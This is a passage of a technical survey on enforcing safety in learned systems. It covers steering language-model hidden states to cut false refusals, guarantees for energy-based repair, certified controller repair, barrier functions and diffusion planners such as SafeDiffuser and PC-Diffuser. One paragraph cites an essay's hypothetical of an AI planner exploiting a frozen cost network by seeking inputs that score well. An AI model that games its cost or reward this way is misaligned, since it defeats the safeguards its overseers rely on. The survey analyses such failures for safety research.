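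Matching refusal phrases is a crude way to tell answers from refusals. It would count a response that begins "I'm sorry to hear about your burn" as a refusal even if the response then explains how to treat the burn, and it would count a vague response as an answer if it avoids the listed phrases. Skifstad and colleagues observed that a steered model can stop refusing without answering, which phrase matching would miss. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that labels for whole responses also hide cases where the model starts to help and then refuses, or the reverse.

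The weakness matters more because they scored the tests with the same kind of phrase matching that produced the training labels. Measured compliance would have risen even if the energy had only learned to avoid "I'm sorry", without improving the answers. At least some of the answers were real. Asked how to whittle a knife from a piece of wood, the unsteered model refused to give instructions for making weapons, while the steered model explained which wood to choose and how to carve it. The paper does not include a human check of all 264 responses, which would show how common such answers were.

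### Steering with the smallest change in probabilities

Energy Landscape Steering limits its changes only through the step size. A vector's length is a poor guide to its effect, however, because a short push in one direction can change the next token while a long push in another does nothing. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, measure the size of a change by its effect on the token probabilities. They intervene only at the last hidden state before the logits, the *pre-logit state*, and add a vector u_t at each position t. They choose these vectors to maximize

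(average reward of the responses) − (λ/2)·Σ_t u_tᵀF_t u_t

The quantity u_tᵀF_t u_t is the variance of the changes that u_t makes to the logits, weighted by each token's original probability. Adding the same amount to every logit is not penalized, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 gives a variance of 0.25, but for a token with probability 0.001 the variance is only about 0.001. The penalty is therefore largest for changes to the relative probabilities of likely tokens.

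It approximates the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradients of the two agree closely for small vectors. The approximation can fail for large vectors, and their proof does not bound the total drift over many consecutive steps.

Unlike Energy Landscape Steering, this method does not need a differentiable score. The reward only has to be a number, so it can come from a program that runs tests on code. In each round, the language model writes 16 responses to the prompt, and the system compares the reward of each with the average of the others. It then shifts the vectors towards the tokens in the better responses and away from those in the worse ones, while the penalty pulls the vectors back towards zero. After 16 rounds, it returns the best of the 256 responses. Tests on the two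 larger models used 32 rounds of 32 responses.

Entesari and colleagues compared their method with picking the best of the same number of unsteered responses, and with AISP, an earlier method that steers the same hidden states. On everyday questions, their method earned the highest reward on three of four models, and AISP did on the fourth. In programming, their method passed the most tests on two of three models and tied with unsteered sampling on the third. Its largest programming gain over unsteered sampling was from 70.3% to 73.9% of tests passed.

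The penalty did what it was meant to do. On 100 questions, they measured the divergence between the steered and the original token probabilities, added up over each response:

| Method | Reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | None |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Steering with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Minimally invasive steering | 9.60 | 47.5 |
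| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |

Penalizing the vectors' length kept the model very close to its original behaviour, but the reward was lower than without any steering. Entesari and colleagues do not show how these methods compare at other penalty strengths, so a weaker length penalty might have done better. The reward model that guided the search also scored the responses to everyday questions, so higher scores need not mean better responses. The researchers did not measure refusals or harmful content.

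### Planning the push through later layers

Energy Landscape Steering trains a separate energy for each layer and does not take into account what later layers will do with a change. Repairing a path one waypoint at a time has a similar weakness. Skifstad and colleagues treat the layers of a language model like the time steps of a robot's motion. If z_k is the hidden state entering layer k and φ_k is what the layer computes, then

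z_(k+1) = φ_k(z_k) + u_k

where u_k is the push that the system adds. To find out which direction to push in, they average the hidden states for toxic prompts and for harmless ones. At each layer, the difference between the averages gives a direction v_k of length 1, and v_k·z_k measures how strongly the current state shows the harmless feature. The target strength β_k is a multiple λ of the distance between the two averages.

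They then choose pushes that keep two things small: the distance of the states from their targets, and the pushes themselves. Both terms are squared, and if each layer behaved like multiplication by a fixed matrix, this would be a classic problem in control theory, the *linear quadratic regulator*. Its exact solution needs no gradient descent:

u_k = (β_k − v_k·z_k)·K_k v_k

The matrix K_k accounts for the later layers. For instance, if the next layer doubles every push along v_k, a smaller push is enough. The push is zero when the feature has its target strength, and it reverses if the feature is too strong. Because this energy is a hand-written quadratic, its slope doesn't reach zero before the target, but it can only represent features that lie along a single direction.

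Because real layers are not linear, Skifstad and colleagues approximate each one by its matrix of derivatives at a typical state, and calculate K_k from these matrices once, before the model is used. This works only if the derivatives are similar at other states. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers. In the middle layers it was only around 0.5, even for prompts on the same subject. The approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where Jiang and colleagues found steering most useful, although they studied a different model.

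The full method reduced the share of Llama-3-8B's continuations that a separate classifier flagged as toxic from 5.14% to 0.12%, with 1,000 prompts per run. Skifstad and colleagues also built a simpler controller that tracks the same targets without a model of the later layers, and it reduced the share to 0.66%. On questions that invite common misconceptions, they multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The full method raised this score from 46.2% to 63.6% on Llama-3-8B, and the simpler controller raised it to 63.0%. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the full method scored 76.3% and the simpler controller 61.5%. The value of planning through the layers thus depends on the task and the model. In some cases, the stronger steering also lowered general knowledge scores.

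### What the methods cost

The methods differ greatly in when they do their work:

| Method | Work before use | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Landscape Steering (Jiang and colleagues) | Training an energy network for each layer | 1.65 s per prompt instead of 1.60 s | None at peak |
| Linear optimal control (Skifstad and colleagues) | Calculating derivatives and one matrix for each layer | 34 tokens per second instead of 47 | 2.0 GB on top of 9.6 GB |
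| Minimally invasive steering (Entesari and colleagues) | None besides the reward model | 49 s per prompt instead of 24 s for the best of 256 | 10.7 GB instead of 3.7 GB |
| Gradient-chosen tokens (Lin and Zhang) | None besides the reward model | 2.5 minutes per response instead of 2.0 for the best of 64 | Less than the best of 64 |

The first two rows are for models with 8 billion parameters and compare steering with ordinary generation. The third is for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The last two rows compare steering with methods that are already slow because they generate many responses. The hardware also differed. Even so, only the first two methods are fast enough for a chat service that answers while the user waits.

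On long reasoning questions, Lin and Zhang raised the threshold so that the token method intervened less often. This let it produce a response in 3.7 minutes, compared with 12.9 for best-of-64 sampling. A similar rule might suit the hidden-state methods, which intervene at every token. The probability-based penalty could also limit a learned energy's pushes at the last layer, and it needs only the model's output weights and token probabilities. Entesari and colleagues tested the penalty only with rewards estimated by sampling, so it is unknown whether it would make steering by a learned energy safer or less disruptive.

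## What gradient descent on a learned energy can guarantee

Papers on gradient-based repair often include a theorem that is easy to overinterpret. A proof that a repair step lowers the learned energy does not show that the energy will fall below the threshold, and even an output whose energy is below the threshold may be unsafe.

A system can check its progress by computing the learned energy after every step, but this does not verify that the result is safe, because the learned energy may be wrong.

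### Lowering the energy

A small step lowers the energy because a smooth function is almost straight over short distances. How small the step must be depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. Let g be the length of the gradient at the start. A repair step with step size η then moves the candidate a distance of ηg.

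If the slope stayed the same throughout the step, the energy would fall by ηg². But after a distance s, the slope may have weakened by up to Ls. Over the whole step this costs at most L(ηg)²/2, so

E(x) − E(x_new) ≥ ηg² − (L/2)η²g² = η(1 − Lη/2)g²

If η is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least ½, so the energy falls by at least (η/2)g², a result known as the *descent lemma*.

The waypoint at 0.6, inside the disc of radius 1, has energy 0.16 without a margin. The gradient there has length 0.8, and L is 2 along the waypoint's line. With η = 0.25, the lemma guarantees that the energy drops by at least 0.08, and the actual drop is 0.12.

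A developer who does not know L can use a *backtracking line search*, which tries a step, computes the new energy, and halves η until the step lowers the energy enough. If the energy is smooth and the gradient is not zero, the search finds such a step after finitely many halvings.

### Reaching the threshold

The energy can fall at every step and still level off above the safety threshold. Summing the guaranteed decreases over K steps shows that the smallest squared gradient norm among those steps is at most 2(E₀ − E_min)/(ηK), where η is the step size, E₀ is the starting energy and E_min is the lowest possible energy. With enough steps, the repair therefore reaches a point where the energy is nearly flat, but that point could be near a safe minimum or a shallow local minimum among unsafe candidates.

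The *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition* rules out such dips. It requires a positive number μ such that everywhere

½‖∇E(x)‖² ≥ μ(E(x) − E_min)

The energy can then be flat only at its minimum. Combined with the descent lemma, the condition gives

E(x_new) − E_min ≤ (1 − ημ)(E(x) − E_min)

Each step therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, which is a *geometric rate*. In the disc example μ is 2, so with η = 0.25 each step at least halves the gap. Getting from 0.16 to 0.01 takes at most four steps by this bound, and actually takes two. The repair reaches any threshold above E_min in a finite number of steps but may never reach E_min, which is why the waypoint without a margin never left the disc.

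Neural energies need not satisfy this condition, and no differentiable energy can satisfy it everywhere around an obstacle. If the energy is higher inside the obstacle than at its edge, it has a highest point somewhere inside, and the gradient there is zero. The disc energy avoids this only because it is not differentiable at the centre, where it has a sharp tip. A single peak rarely matters because few repairs start exactly on it, but plateaus do matter. Ahmed and Begum report that without their hill loss, 12% of unsafe states lay on plateaus where a correction would stall.

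The condition only has to hold along the path the repair takes, but a developer does not know that path in advance. In practice, the developer can run the loop and use the fallback if it fails. A repair that stalls above the threshold makes the system less useful, but the system can detect the failure.

### From low energy to a safe output

To connect the learned energy with safety, suppose there is a true energy E_true that matches the true constraint exactly, so that a candidate is safe whenever E_true(x) ≤ τ. Suppose also that the learned and true energies differ by at most ε everywhere the search can go. If the repair stops at a candidate with E(x) ≤ τ − ε, then

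E_true(x) ≤ E(x) + ε ≤ τ

and the output is safe. The proof does not depend on the gradient or on how the search found x. It also uses only half of the assumption, namely that the learned energy never understates the danger by more than ε. Overstating it may cause needless repairs, but does not let an unsafe output pass.

Suppose the obstacle has a true radius of 1 but the network has learned a radius of 0.9. A developer adds a margin of 0.05 and aims the repair at 0.95. With η = 0.25, the waypoint moves from 0.6 to 0.775, then 0.863, then 0.906. The loop stops there because the waypoint is outside the learned disc, but it is still 0.094 inside the real obstacle.

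Measured as a distance, the learned energy is 0.9 − |x| and the true energy is 1 − |x|, so ε is 0.1. The repair may therefore stop only when the learned energy is −0.1 or lower, which means the waypoint is at least 1 from the centre. If the developer aims at 1.05 and enforces this rule, the waypoint stops at 1.02 after four steps.

### Why a low test error is not enough

The bound ε is hard to find because it must cover the worst error, while tests usually measure the average. Suppose a learned energy is exactly right for 999 of every 1,000 test candidates and too low by 5 for the remaining one. The average error is 0.005, but ε is at least 5. Repair is also more likely to reach such a candidate than its frequency in the test suggests, because it moves towards low energies, including those that are low by mistake.

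A repair loop also checks several candidates, and each check could mistakenly pass an unsafe one. TAIL-Safe's error rate on unsafe states is 0.84%. If ten unsafe candidates each had that chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would pass is about 8%. Candidates along a repair path are not independent, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

Ahmed and Begum also report an expected calibration error of 0.37, which they call reasonable. By the usual definition, this would mean that the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points.

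### Where an error bound could come from

Formal verification of the network could provide ε. The simplest method starts with a range for each input and calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the energy. These bounds hold for every input in the range, but they widen with each layer because the calculation ignores that neurons cannot all reach their extremes at once. The developer also needs bounds on the true energy over the same range, which requires a formula for the true constraint.

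Another approach is to measure the error at many points and limit how much it can change between them. If the error is at most δ at every sample, every candidate is within a distance r of a sample, and the error changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

ε = δ + Kr

K has to cover changes in both energies. Spectral normalization limits the slope of the learned energy, but the true energy may jump, for example where a tiny shift makes a grasp slip. Ahmed and Begum argue that an action between two safe ones is likely to be safe because the scores vary smoothly. This argument can fail when an obstacle lies between two safe waypoints.

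The number of samples required is a further problem. An action in TAIL-Safe consists of eight numbers. Suppose each has a range of 1, K is 2.5, and the error at every sample is zero. An ε of 0.1 then requires a sample within 0.04 of every action, which takes about 2.8 trillion points on a regular grid. Those points cover only one state of the robot, and a state consists of another 149 numbers.

*Conformal calibration* uses ranks, so it needs no assumptions about slopes. Suppose a developer sorts 999 unsafe candidates by their learned energy. A new unsafe candidate from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. If the system accepts only candidates with energy below the tenth-lowest of the original 999, the new candidate has at most a 1% chance of passing.

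Repair breaks this guarantee because it changes the distribution of candidates. The loop adjusts each candidate until its energy is below the threshold, so every candidate it returns passes, including any that are still unsafe. The developer therefore has to calibrate on repaired candidates.

A developer could repair the plan or output for each of 99 test problems with larger and larger margins, check the results against the true constraint, and record the smallest margin at which the result is safe and remains safe at every larger margin. Using the 95th smallest of these 99 margins gives at least a 95% chance of a safe result on a new problem from the same source. For a robot, each test problem has to be a whole attempt at the task, because one correction changes all later states.

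This result holds on average over problems and does not give an ε that covers all candidates. Some kinds of problem may fail much more than 5% of the time, and the guarantee no longer holds if the problems change, for example when attackers adapt their prompts. Calibration also requires a reliable way to judge true safety, such as an accurate simulator or human reviewers.

### The theorem in Energy Landscape Steering

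Jiang and colleagues' theorem is only about lowering the learned energy. It applies to any step size η below 2/λ, where λ is the energy's largest curvature at the starting hidden state. The proof approximates the energy by a quadratic function and drops the remaining terms, which shrink like η³. These terms are negligible for very small steps, but not for every step the theorem allows.

A counterexample in one dimension is

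E(h) = −h + 0.05h² + h⁴

At h = 0 the gradient is −1 and the curvature is 0.1, so the theorem allows any step size below 20. But a step size of 2 moves h to 2 and raises the energy from 0 to 14.2. The descent lemma avoids this error because L bounds the curvature along the whole step. Jiang and colleagues chose their step sizes by trial rather than from the curvature, so it is unclear whether the corrected condition held in their experiments.

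They also argue that repeated steps turn a hidden state that would lead to a false refusal into a desirable one. They reason that the gradient must shrink to zero because the energy keeps falling and has a lower limit. They conclude that the state settles in a local minimum and that all local minima are desirable. But the gradient could also be zero on a plateau or at a saddle point. Their lemma about training shows only that a desirable state is highly likely to have lower energy than an undesirable one. It also doesn't cover hidden states that never occurred in training, and a minimum could lie among those.

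The lemma's proof also has a gap because it calculates how a training update changes one example's energy while ignoring the other examples' effect on that update. All examples share the same weights, so an update that lowers the energy of one desirable state can raise the energy of another.

Jiang and colleagues add that steering finds the hidden state most likely to be desirable. But they define this likelihood as proportional to e^(−E/τ), where τ is the training temperature, so the claim means only that steering moves the hidden state toward low energy.

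When Jiang and colleagues trained the energy on 2,000 prompts from a different collection, the steered Llama-3.1-8B answered 10.7% of the larger set of harmful requests, compared with 9.4% with the original training prompts. The difference could be due to chance, but the theorem applies equally to both energies, so it could not have shown which was safer.

### Proposition 1 in TAIL-Safe

Ahmed and Begum's Proposition 1, restated in terms of energy, is that each normalized step lowers the energy by at least ηc, for some positive c, whenever the gradient is nonzero. But the proof sets c = g − ηL/2, which is positive only if the gradient's length g exceeds ηL/2. With their step size of η = 0.05 and L = 2.5, g must exceed 0.0625.

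The proof also uses the wrong L. The descent lemma needs a limit on how fast the gradient changes, but spectral normalization limits how fast the energy changes. For example, the slope of sin(100x)/100 is never steeper than 1, but it swings from 1 to −1 within a distance of about 0.03. The proposition can be fixed, because the network's smooth activation functions ensure that its gradient changes at a finite rate. If that rate is much higher than 2.5, the steps have to be smaller.

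Even the limit of 2.5 on the energy's slope is less certain than it looks. Ahmed and Begum measured a maximum of 2.31 on a sample, which can disprove an upper limit but not prove one. They also report normalizing every layer so that it stretches no input by more than a factor of 1. Their activation function never has a slope above 1, so the whole network's slope should be at most 1, which contradicts the measured 2.31. Either the network contains some further scaling or the normalization was inexact.

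The ablation results nevertheless fit the proof's condition. The ablations used steps of 0.2, for which g must exceed 0.25. Only the version with the hill loss had an average gradient longer than 0.25, and all of its corrections succeeded.

Ahmed and Begum describe the gradient as a heuristic substitute for the direction that is actually safer, and they do not present the proposition as a proof of safety.

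### Is a system that minimizes safety costs safe by construction?

LeCun's proposed AI would minimize fixed guardrail costs along with its task cost. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) points out that this is the same procedure as model predictive control, which engineers use to steer machines by repeatedly optimizing a predicted course.

Part of the argument is a criticism of fine-tuning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, LeCun argues that developers can train a language model on common questions, but there will always be a long tail of others on which it may fail. He is talking about wrong answers, but the same applies to unsafe ones. A system that minimizes guardrail costs applies them to every plan, however unusual the request, and no later training can weaken them.

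This is an advantage over a model whose safety depends entirely on past training. But because the guardrail is one term in a weighted sum, a large enough task benefit can outweigh it, and the search can also get stuck. A system could deal with both problems by refusing to act while the guardrail cost is too high. That check fails only if the cost, or the predicted future it scores, is wrong.

According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that, under certain conditions, planning in a learned world model produces the same actions as planning with the true variables. These conditions include that the variables follow a Gaussian distribution and that the training data cover the possible states roughly evenly.

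In a test on a simulated arm with two joints, the model's internal variables accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when exploration was even, but never more than 50% when the data came from an arm pursuing goals. Robots at work mostly produce goal-directed data, so the conditions may be hard to meet in practice. The theorem also does not show that the costs are right.

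An online essay, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, focuses on the cost functions that LeCun wants to hard-wire. Nobody knows how to write a formula for treating people well, so developers might instead train a network to score how content people look on video, then freeze it and use it as a cost function. Freezing the network stops its scoring from drifting but also preserves its mistakes, which the planner can exploit because it searches for whatever scores best. In the essay's hypothetical example, an AI discovers that films with certain altered textures score extremely well, so it wants to keep watching them.

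In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun explains that training should make the energy low around the training data and higher elsewhere. This supports this objection, because low energy then indicates that something is familiar but not necessarily safe.

People design guardrail costs, which can have gaps, just like the sandboxes meant to isolate AI agents. LeCun remains confident that good design can prevent accidents. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed leaky sandboxes for recent incidents with AI agents and called the incidents "totally preventable".

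Companies have begun to use similar arguments. TWiT.tv's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes an interview with Patrick Hillmann of Logical Intelligence, which sells energy-based models for critical systems. It stresses that the models always pick the lowest-energy outcome and therefore give repeatable results. Repeatability makes testing easier, but if the energy function is wrong, the system repeats the same mistake.

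"Safe by construction" is therefore accurate only where engineers can write the cost exactly and limit prediction errors. The margin result still applies to a learned cost, but it requires a value for ε.

### Certified repair of a controller

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a repair method that comes with a proof of safety. ReachECO changes the controller itself before use, without a learned energy or gradient descent. It works on controllers that divide all possible states into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each.

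ReachECO starts with a set of initial states and, step by step, calculates a region that is certain to contain every state the system could reach next. If the region touches the unsafe set, the method searches for other actions that would avoid it. If it is too late to avoid it, the method goes back one step and tries again. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver combines the repairs into a single controller. Once the reachable region stops growing and does not touch the unsafe set, the controller is safe for all future time.

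Kresse and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. They trained five controllers, which crashed in 12.2% to 33.4% of 1,000 test drives each. After repair there were no crashes in any of the 5,000 drives, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. For these repairs, they gave ReachECO the exact rule for when braking can still prevent a collision. It also certified all five controllers without the rule, when full braking was the only alternative action it tried:

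| Method | Knew the braking rule | Certified | Share of outputs changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 8.2% | 2 s |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 12.6% | 19 s |
| Fine-tuning on failures found by a verifier | Yes | Yes | 96.9% | 25 s |
| Further reinforcement learning | No | No | 41.4% | 47 s |

The last row is for a different type of network, so the comparison is not exact. None of that network's five training runs eliminated collisions, even in sampled drives.

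A second test shows why the certificate is stronger evidence of safety than simulated runs. A controller steering a car between obstacles had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of these cells. The danger there may have been a rare failure that the runs missed, or a false alarm, since the calculated region is larger than the set of states the car can actually reach.

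ReachECO needs no ε because it works with the true constraint, which in the car-following test is that the distance stays above zero. But it needs reliable equations for how the system moves, and the certificate covers only the chosen initial states. The equations in the car-following test allow a relative acceleration of 100 metres per second squared, roughly ten times what ordinary brakes can achieve. With that acceleration, a car closing at 20 metres per second could avoid a collision from just over 2 metres away.

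The method has also been practical only for small systems. The car-following problem has two state variables, and spacecraft docking, the largest problem Kresse and colleagues tried, has four. One of the three docking repairs took more than an hour. Dividing each of the 149 numbers in TAIL-Safe's state into just ten intervals would produce 10^149 cells.

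## Enforcing constraints with projection and barrier functions

A weighted penalty lets a planner trade safety against its other goals, so no finite weight could move the waypoint out of the disc unless the designer added a margin. A *hard constraint* rules out this trade. Instead of minimizing ‖x − x₀‖² + wE(x), the system solves

minimize ‖x − x₀‖² subject to b(x) ≥ 0

where b is positive for safe candidates and corresponds to −E. There is no weight to choose, and an unsafe candidate cannot be a solution, however well it would do the task.

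### Projection

The solution is the *projection* of x₀ onto the safe set, meaning the nearest candidate that satisfies the constraint. (The projector in Planning as Descent instead returns a plan to the data manifold.) For the waypoint at (0.6, 0) inside a disc of radius 1, dividing the waypoint by its distance from the centre gives the projection, (1, 0), in one step.

Projection is usually cheap if the safe set is *convex*, which means that the straight line between any two safe candidates is also safe. There is then only one nearest point, and standard solvers find it reliably. Clipping a command to a motor's limits is a projection onto a box. If the safe set has a single flat boundary, so that a candidate is safe when a·x ≥ c, the projection is

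x + max(0, (c − a·x)/|a|²)·a

With several flat boundaries there is usually no such formula, but minimizing a squared distance subject to linear inequalities is still a *quadratic program*. Computers solve small ones in milliseconds.

The free space around an obstacle is not convex. A robot can pass on the left or the right, but the point halfway between those two positions may be inside the obstacle. A solver may therefore have to compare many separate possibilities, or return a point that is nearest only within its neighbourhood.

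Kim and colleagues measured how long projection can take in a simulated parking task. Their planner refines 20,000 candidate plans of 50 commands each over 100 denoising steps. In one version, they projected each command onto the set of commands that keep the vehicle's next state safe, which can require 100 million projections to produce one plan. With only six round obstacles, planning for an ordinary car took 33 minutes on average. For a truck with a trailer, every attempt reached the one-hour time limit. A planner that corrects a single plan would need far fewer projections.

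### The barrier condition

A barrier function makes the problem easier by limiting how a candidate moves instead of where it ends up. If the candidate moves with velocity u, the chain rule gives ∇b·u as the rate at which b changes. The barrier condition is

∇b·u + αb ≥ 0

where α is a positive number. Far inside the safe set, b is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary b is zero and may not fall at all. If the condition holds at every moment, b never drops below b₀e^(−αt), where b₀ is its starting value, so a candidate that starts safe stays safe. For a candidate that starts unsafe, the condition forces b to rise towards zero, though it may never quite get there.

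At any given point, b and ∇b are fixed, so the permitted velocities all lie on one side of a flat boundary. They form a convex set even where the safe positions do not, and the projection formula applies. To derive the smallest correction directly, note that only a change along ∇b affects the condition. A sideways change would make the correction longer without helping, so the corrected velocity must have the form u + λ∇b. Putting this into the condition gives

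∇b·u + λ|∇b|² + αb ≥ 0

and the smallest λ that satisfies it is

λ = max(0, −(∇b·u + αb)/|∇b|²)

For example, suppose a robot with b = 0.2, ∇b = (1, 0) and α = 1 proposes a velocity of (−1, 0), straight towards the obstacle. The left side of the barrier condition is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so λ is 0.8 and the corrected velocity is (−0.2, 0). The robot still moves towards the obstacle, but at a fifth of the proposed speed. If it had proposed (−1, 0.5), the corrected velocity would be (−0.2, 0.5), with the sideways motion unchanged.

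Because ∇b = −∇E, adding λ∇b is a repair step, and the constraint sets its size. The step still needs a usable gradient, since a very small gradient makes the step very large. For a robot at rest at an unsafe point with b = −0.2 and a gradient of length 0.01, the formula gives a speed of 20.

A computer also has to hold each velocity for a short time. In the example, b falls by 0.2 per second and reaches zero after one second, so the robot crosses the boundary if the next correction comes any later. Planners that work in steps can use a discrete version of the condition, as Liu, Sun and Zhang (2026) do in *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors*:

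b(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)·b(x_k)

With γ = 0.2, one step may reduce b by at most 20% of its current value. Ravula and Ramesh built the same rule into their training loss.

### SafeDiffuser

Guidance pushes a diffusion model's output towards safety by an amount that depends on a chosen scale, with no guarantee that the push is large enough. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, preprint 2023, published at ICLR 2025) replaces the push with a barrier condition.

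They treat denoising as a system that a controller can steer. From one denoising step to the next, every waypoint of the unfinished path moves a little. Dividing this movement by the length of the step gives a velocity, to which the barrier condition can apply. Each denoising step then runs as follows:

1. The diffusion model proposes the next, slightly cleaner path.
2. The system calculates the velocity that would take each waypoint there.
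3. A quadratic program finds the nearest velocities that satisfy the barrier condition for every waypoint and every constraint.
4. The waypoints move at the corrected velocities.

If there is one obstacle and the constraint involves only position, applying the formula for λ to each waypoint separately gives the solution in step 3.

Denoising starts from noise, so some waypoints are usually inside obstacles at first. The condition moves them towards the edge more and more slowly, much like the waypoint that never left the disc. Xiao and colleagues rely on the sampler's random noise to carry them across the edge. If a waypoint has probability p of crossing at each step, the probability that it has crossed after n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. With p = 10% and 20 steps, this probability is only 88%.

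The strictest of their three versions, the *robust-safe* diffuser, imposes the full condition at every denoising step, which can trap parts of the path. Once a waypoint is outside an obstacle, the condition keeps it outside. But early in denoising, the waypoint's position is mostly noise, so it may be on the wrong side of the obstacle. When later steps push it through the obstacle towards its neighbours, the barrier stops it at the edge. In a maze test, Xiao and colleagues found finished paths with individual waypoints stuck this way. Every waypoint was safe, but a robot could not follow a path that jumps to the far side of an obstacle and back.

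The other two versions are less strict early in denoising. The *relaxed-safe* diffuser lets the quadratic program violate the condition for a penalty, and reduces the permitted violation to zero by the end of denoising. It can then run extra steps under the full condition so that the path can recover from late corrections. The *time-varying-safe* diffuser replaces b ≥ 0 with b ≥ c, where c rises during denoising. For a waypoint that starts at b = −0.9, c could rise from −0.9 to 0. Every waypoint then satisfies its constraint from the beginning, so the proof for this version does not depend on the noise being favorable.

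Xiao and colleagues tested the method on Diffuser, the trajectory planner by Janner and colleagues. The maze contained two forbidden regions, and in each, b is −1 at the centre and 0 at the edge. Without correction, b was −0.98 in the first region and −0.89 in the second, so the paths ran almost through the middle of the first and well inside the second. With gradient guidance, the values were −0.79 and −0.98. With the barrier condition, any remaining violation was less than a millionth, which they attributed to rounding or to the gaps between steps.

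| Task | Score without barrier | Score with barrier | Seconds per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.016 | 0.762 to 0.806 | 0.007 → 0.106 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.346 | 0.312 | 0.037 → 0.183 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.455 | 0.430 | 0.038 → 0.170 |
| Robot arm | 0.650 | 0.925 | 0.038 → 0.088 |

The maze scores varied so much between runs that the apparent drop is uncertain. The arm did better with the barrier, perhaps because the limits on its joints also prevented collisions. With the 50 extra denoising steps, a maze plan takes about 32 seconds instead of 2.

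Simple clipping kept the walker's head below a roof as well as the quadratic program did, but it could not handle a limit that combined the head's height with its upward speed. There was no obvious way to divide the correction between height and speed when clipping, while the quadratic program divides it automatically.

### Safe waypoints, unsafe movement

*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) makes the main criticism of this approach. SafeDiffuser's barrier condition limits how a waypoint shifts from one denoising step to the next, but not how the robot moves from one waypoint to the next. The finished waypoints may therefore all lie in the safe set and still describe a motion that no car could perform, and a car that tries to follow them will deviate from them.

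Later measurements support the criticism. Jang, Ancha and colleagues tested SafeDiffuser in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026). In one test, a simulated hopping robot had to stay below a ceiling. Every plan satisfied the barrier constraint at every waypoint, yet the robot went above the ceiling in 85% of runs. In a simulated warehouse, the robot entered a forbidden region in 19% of runs, and on a race track the car did so in 80%. On a second track, the corrected waypoints were so scattered that no plan followed the track.

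Ku and Lyu apply the barrier condition over driving time. At each denoising step, their system takes the clean estimate of the car's path and simulates a car following it, using a simple model of steering and speed. At every simulated moment, it checks the distance to nearby vehicles and slows the car if necessary. It then adds noise to the corrected path and returns it to the diffusion model, which can adapt the rest of the plan.

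The filter leaves the steering alone. A filter that can also steer may push the car into another lane, and in one of Ku and Lyu's examples a predictive controller with barrier constraints swerved into oncoming traffic. Changing only the speed v also simplifies the mathematics. The barrier then changes at the rate c·v, where c depends on the car's position, heading and steering, and the condition becomes

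c·v ≥ −αb

If an obstacle is straight ahead, c is −1. If the car has 4 metres to spare beyond the required distance and α = 1 per second, it may then drive at up to 4 metres per second. A speed of zero satisfies the condition whenever b is not negative, so the filter always has a solution.

The rate c·v in this proof counts only the car's own movement, so the formula treats a stationary car as safe even when another vehicle is about to hit it. The proof also assumes the car can choose its speed freely, with no limit on braking. In practice, the filter includes slack variables, which let it break the condition when it finds no better option.

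Ku and Lyu tested the system on the 68 scenes of a driving benchmark in which the original diffusion planner had crashed:

| Method | Scenes with a collision | Driving score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Guidance with a distance gradient | 74.3% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, three versions | 78.6% to 88.6% | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Predictive control with barrier constraints | 79.3% | 0.10 |
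| PC-Diffuser | 10.3% | 0.59 |

The test scenes were chosen because the original planner failed in them, so almost any change to it would have avoided some of the crashes. The comparison with the other methods is therefore more informative than the drop from 100%. The driving score also rose on ordinary scenes, from 0.83 to 0.88 on one standard set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a harder one.

When the car model was replaced with a simpler rule that only slowed the car along its path, the collision rate rose to 21.3%. This is still far below the other methods' rates, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the path and applying the barrier in driving time, though the experiment does not separate their effects.

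Planning took five times as long as with the original planner and produced about two plans per second. Running the filter only once, on the finished plan, took 1.5 times as long and left collisions in 16.9% of scenes. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated cars that crowd the vehicle from all sides. The missing term for other vehicles' movement may also contribute.

### Testing a way to stop

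Kim and colleagues use a *shield* instead of a barrier function or its gradient. The shield requires exact equations for how the vehicle moves and a backup manoeuvre that can bring it to a permanently safe state. In the parking task, the backup is to brake to a standstill. Before accepting a command, the shield simulates it followed by the backup. If the vehicle would stop without a collision, the shield accepts the command and goes on to the next. Otherwise, it uses the backup for the rest of the plan.

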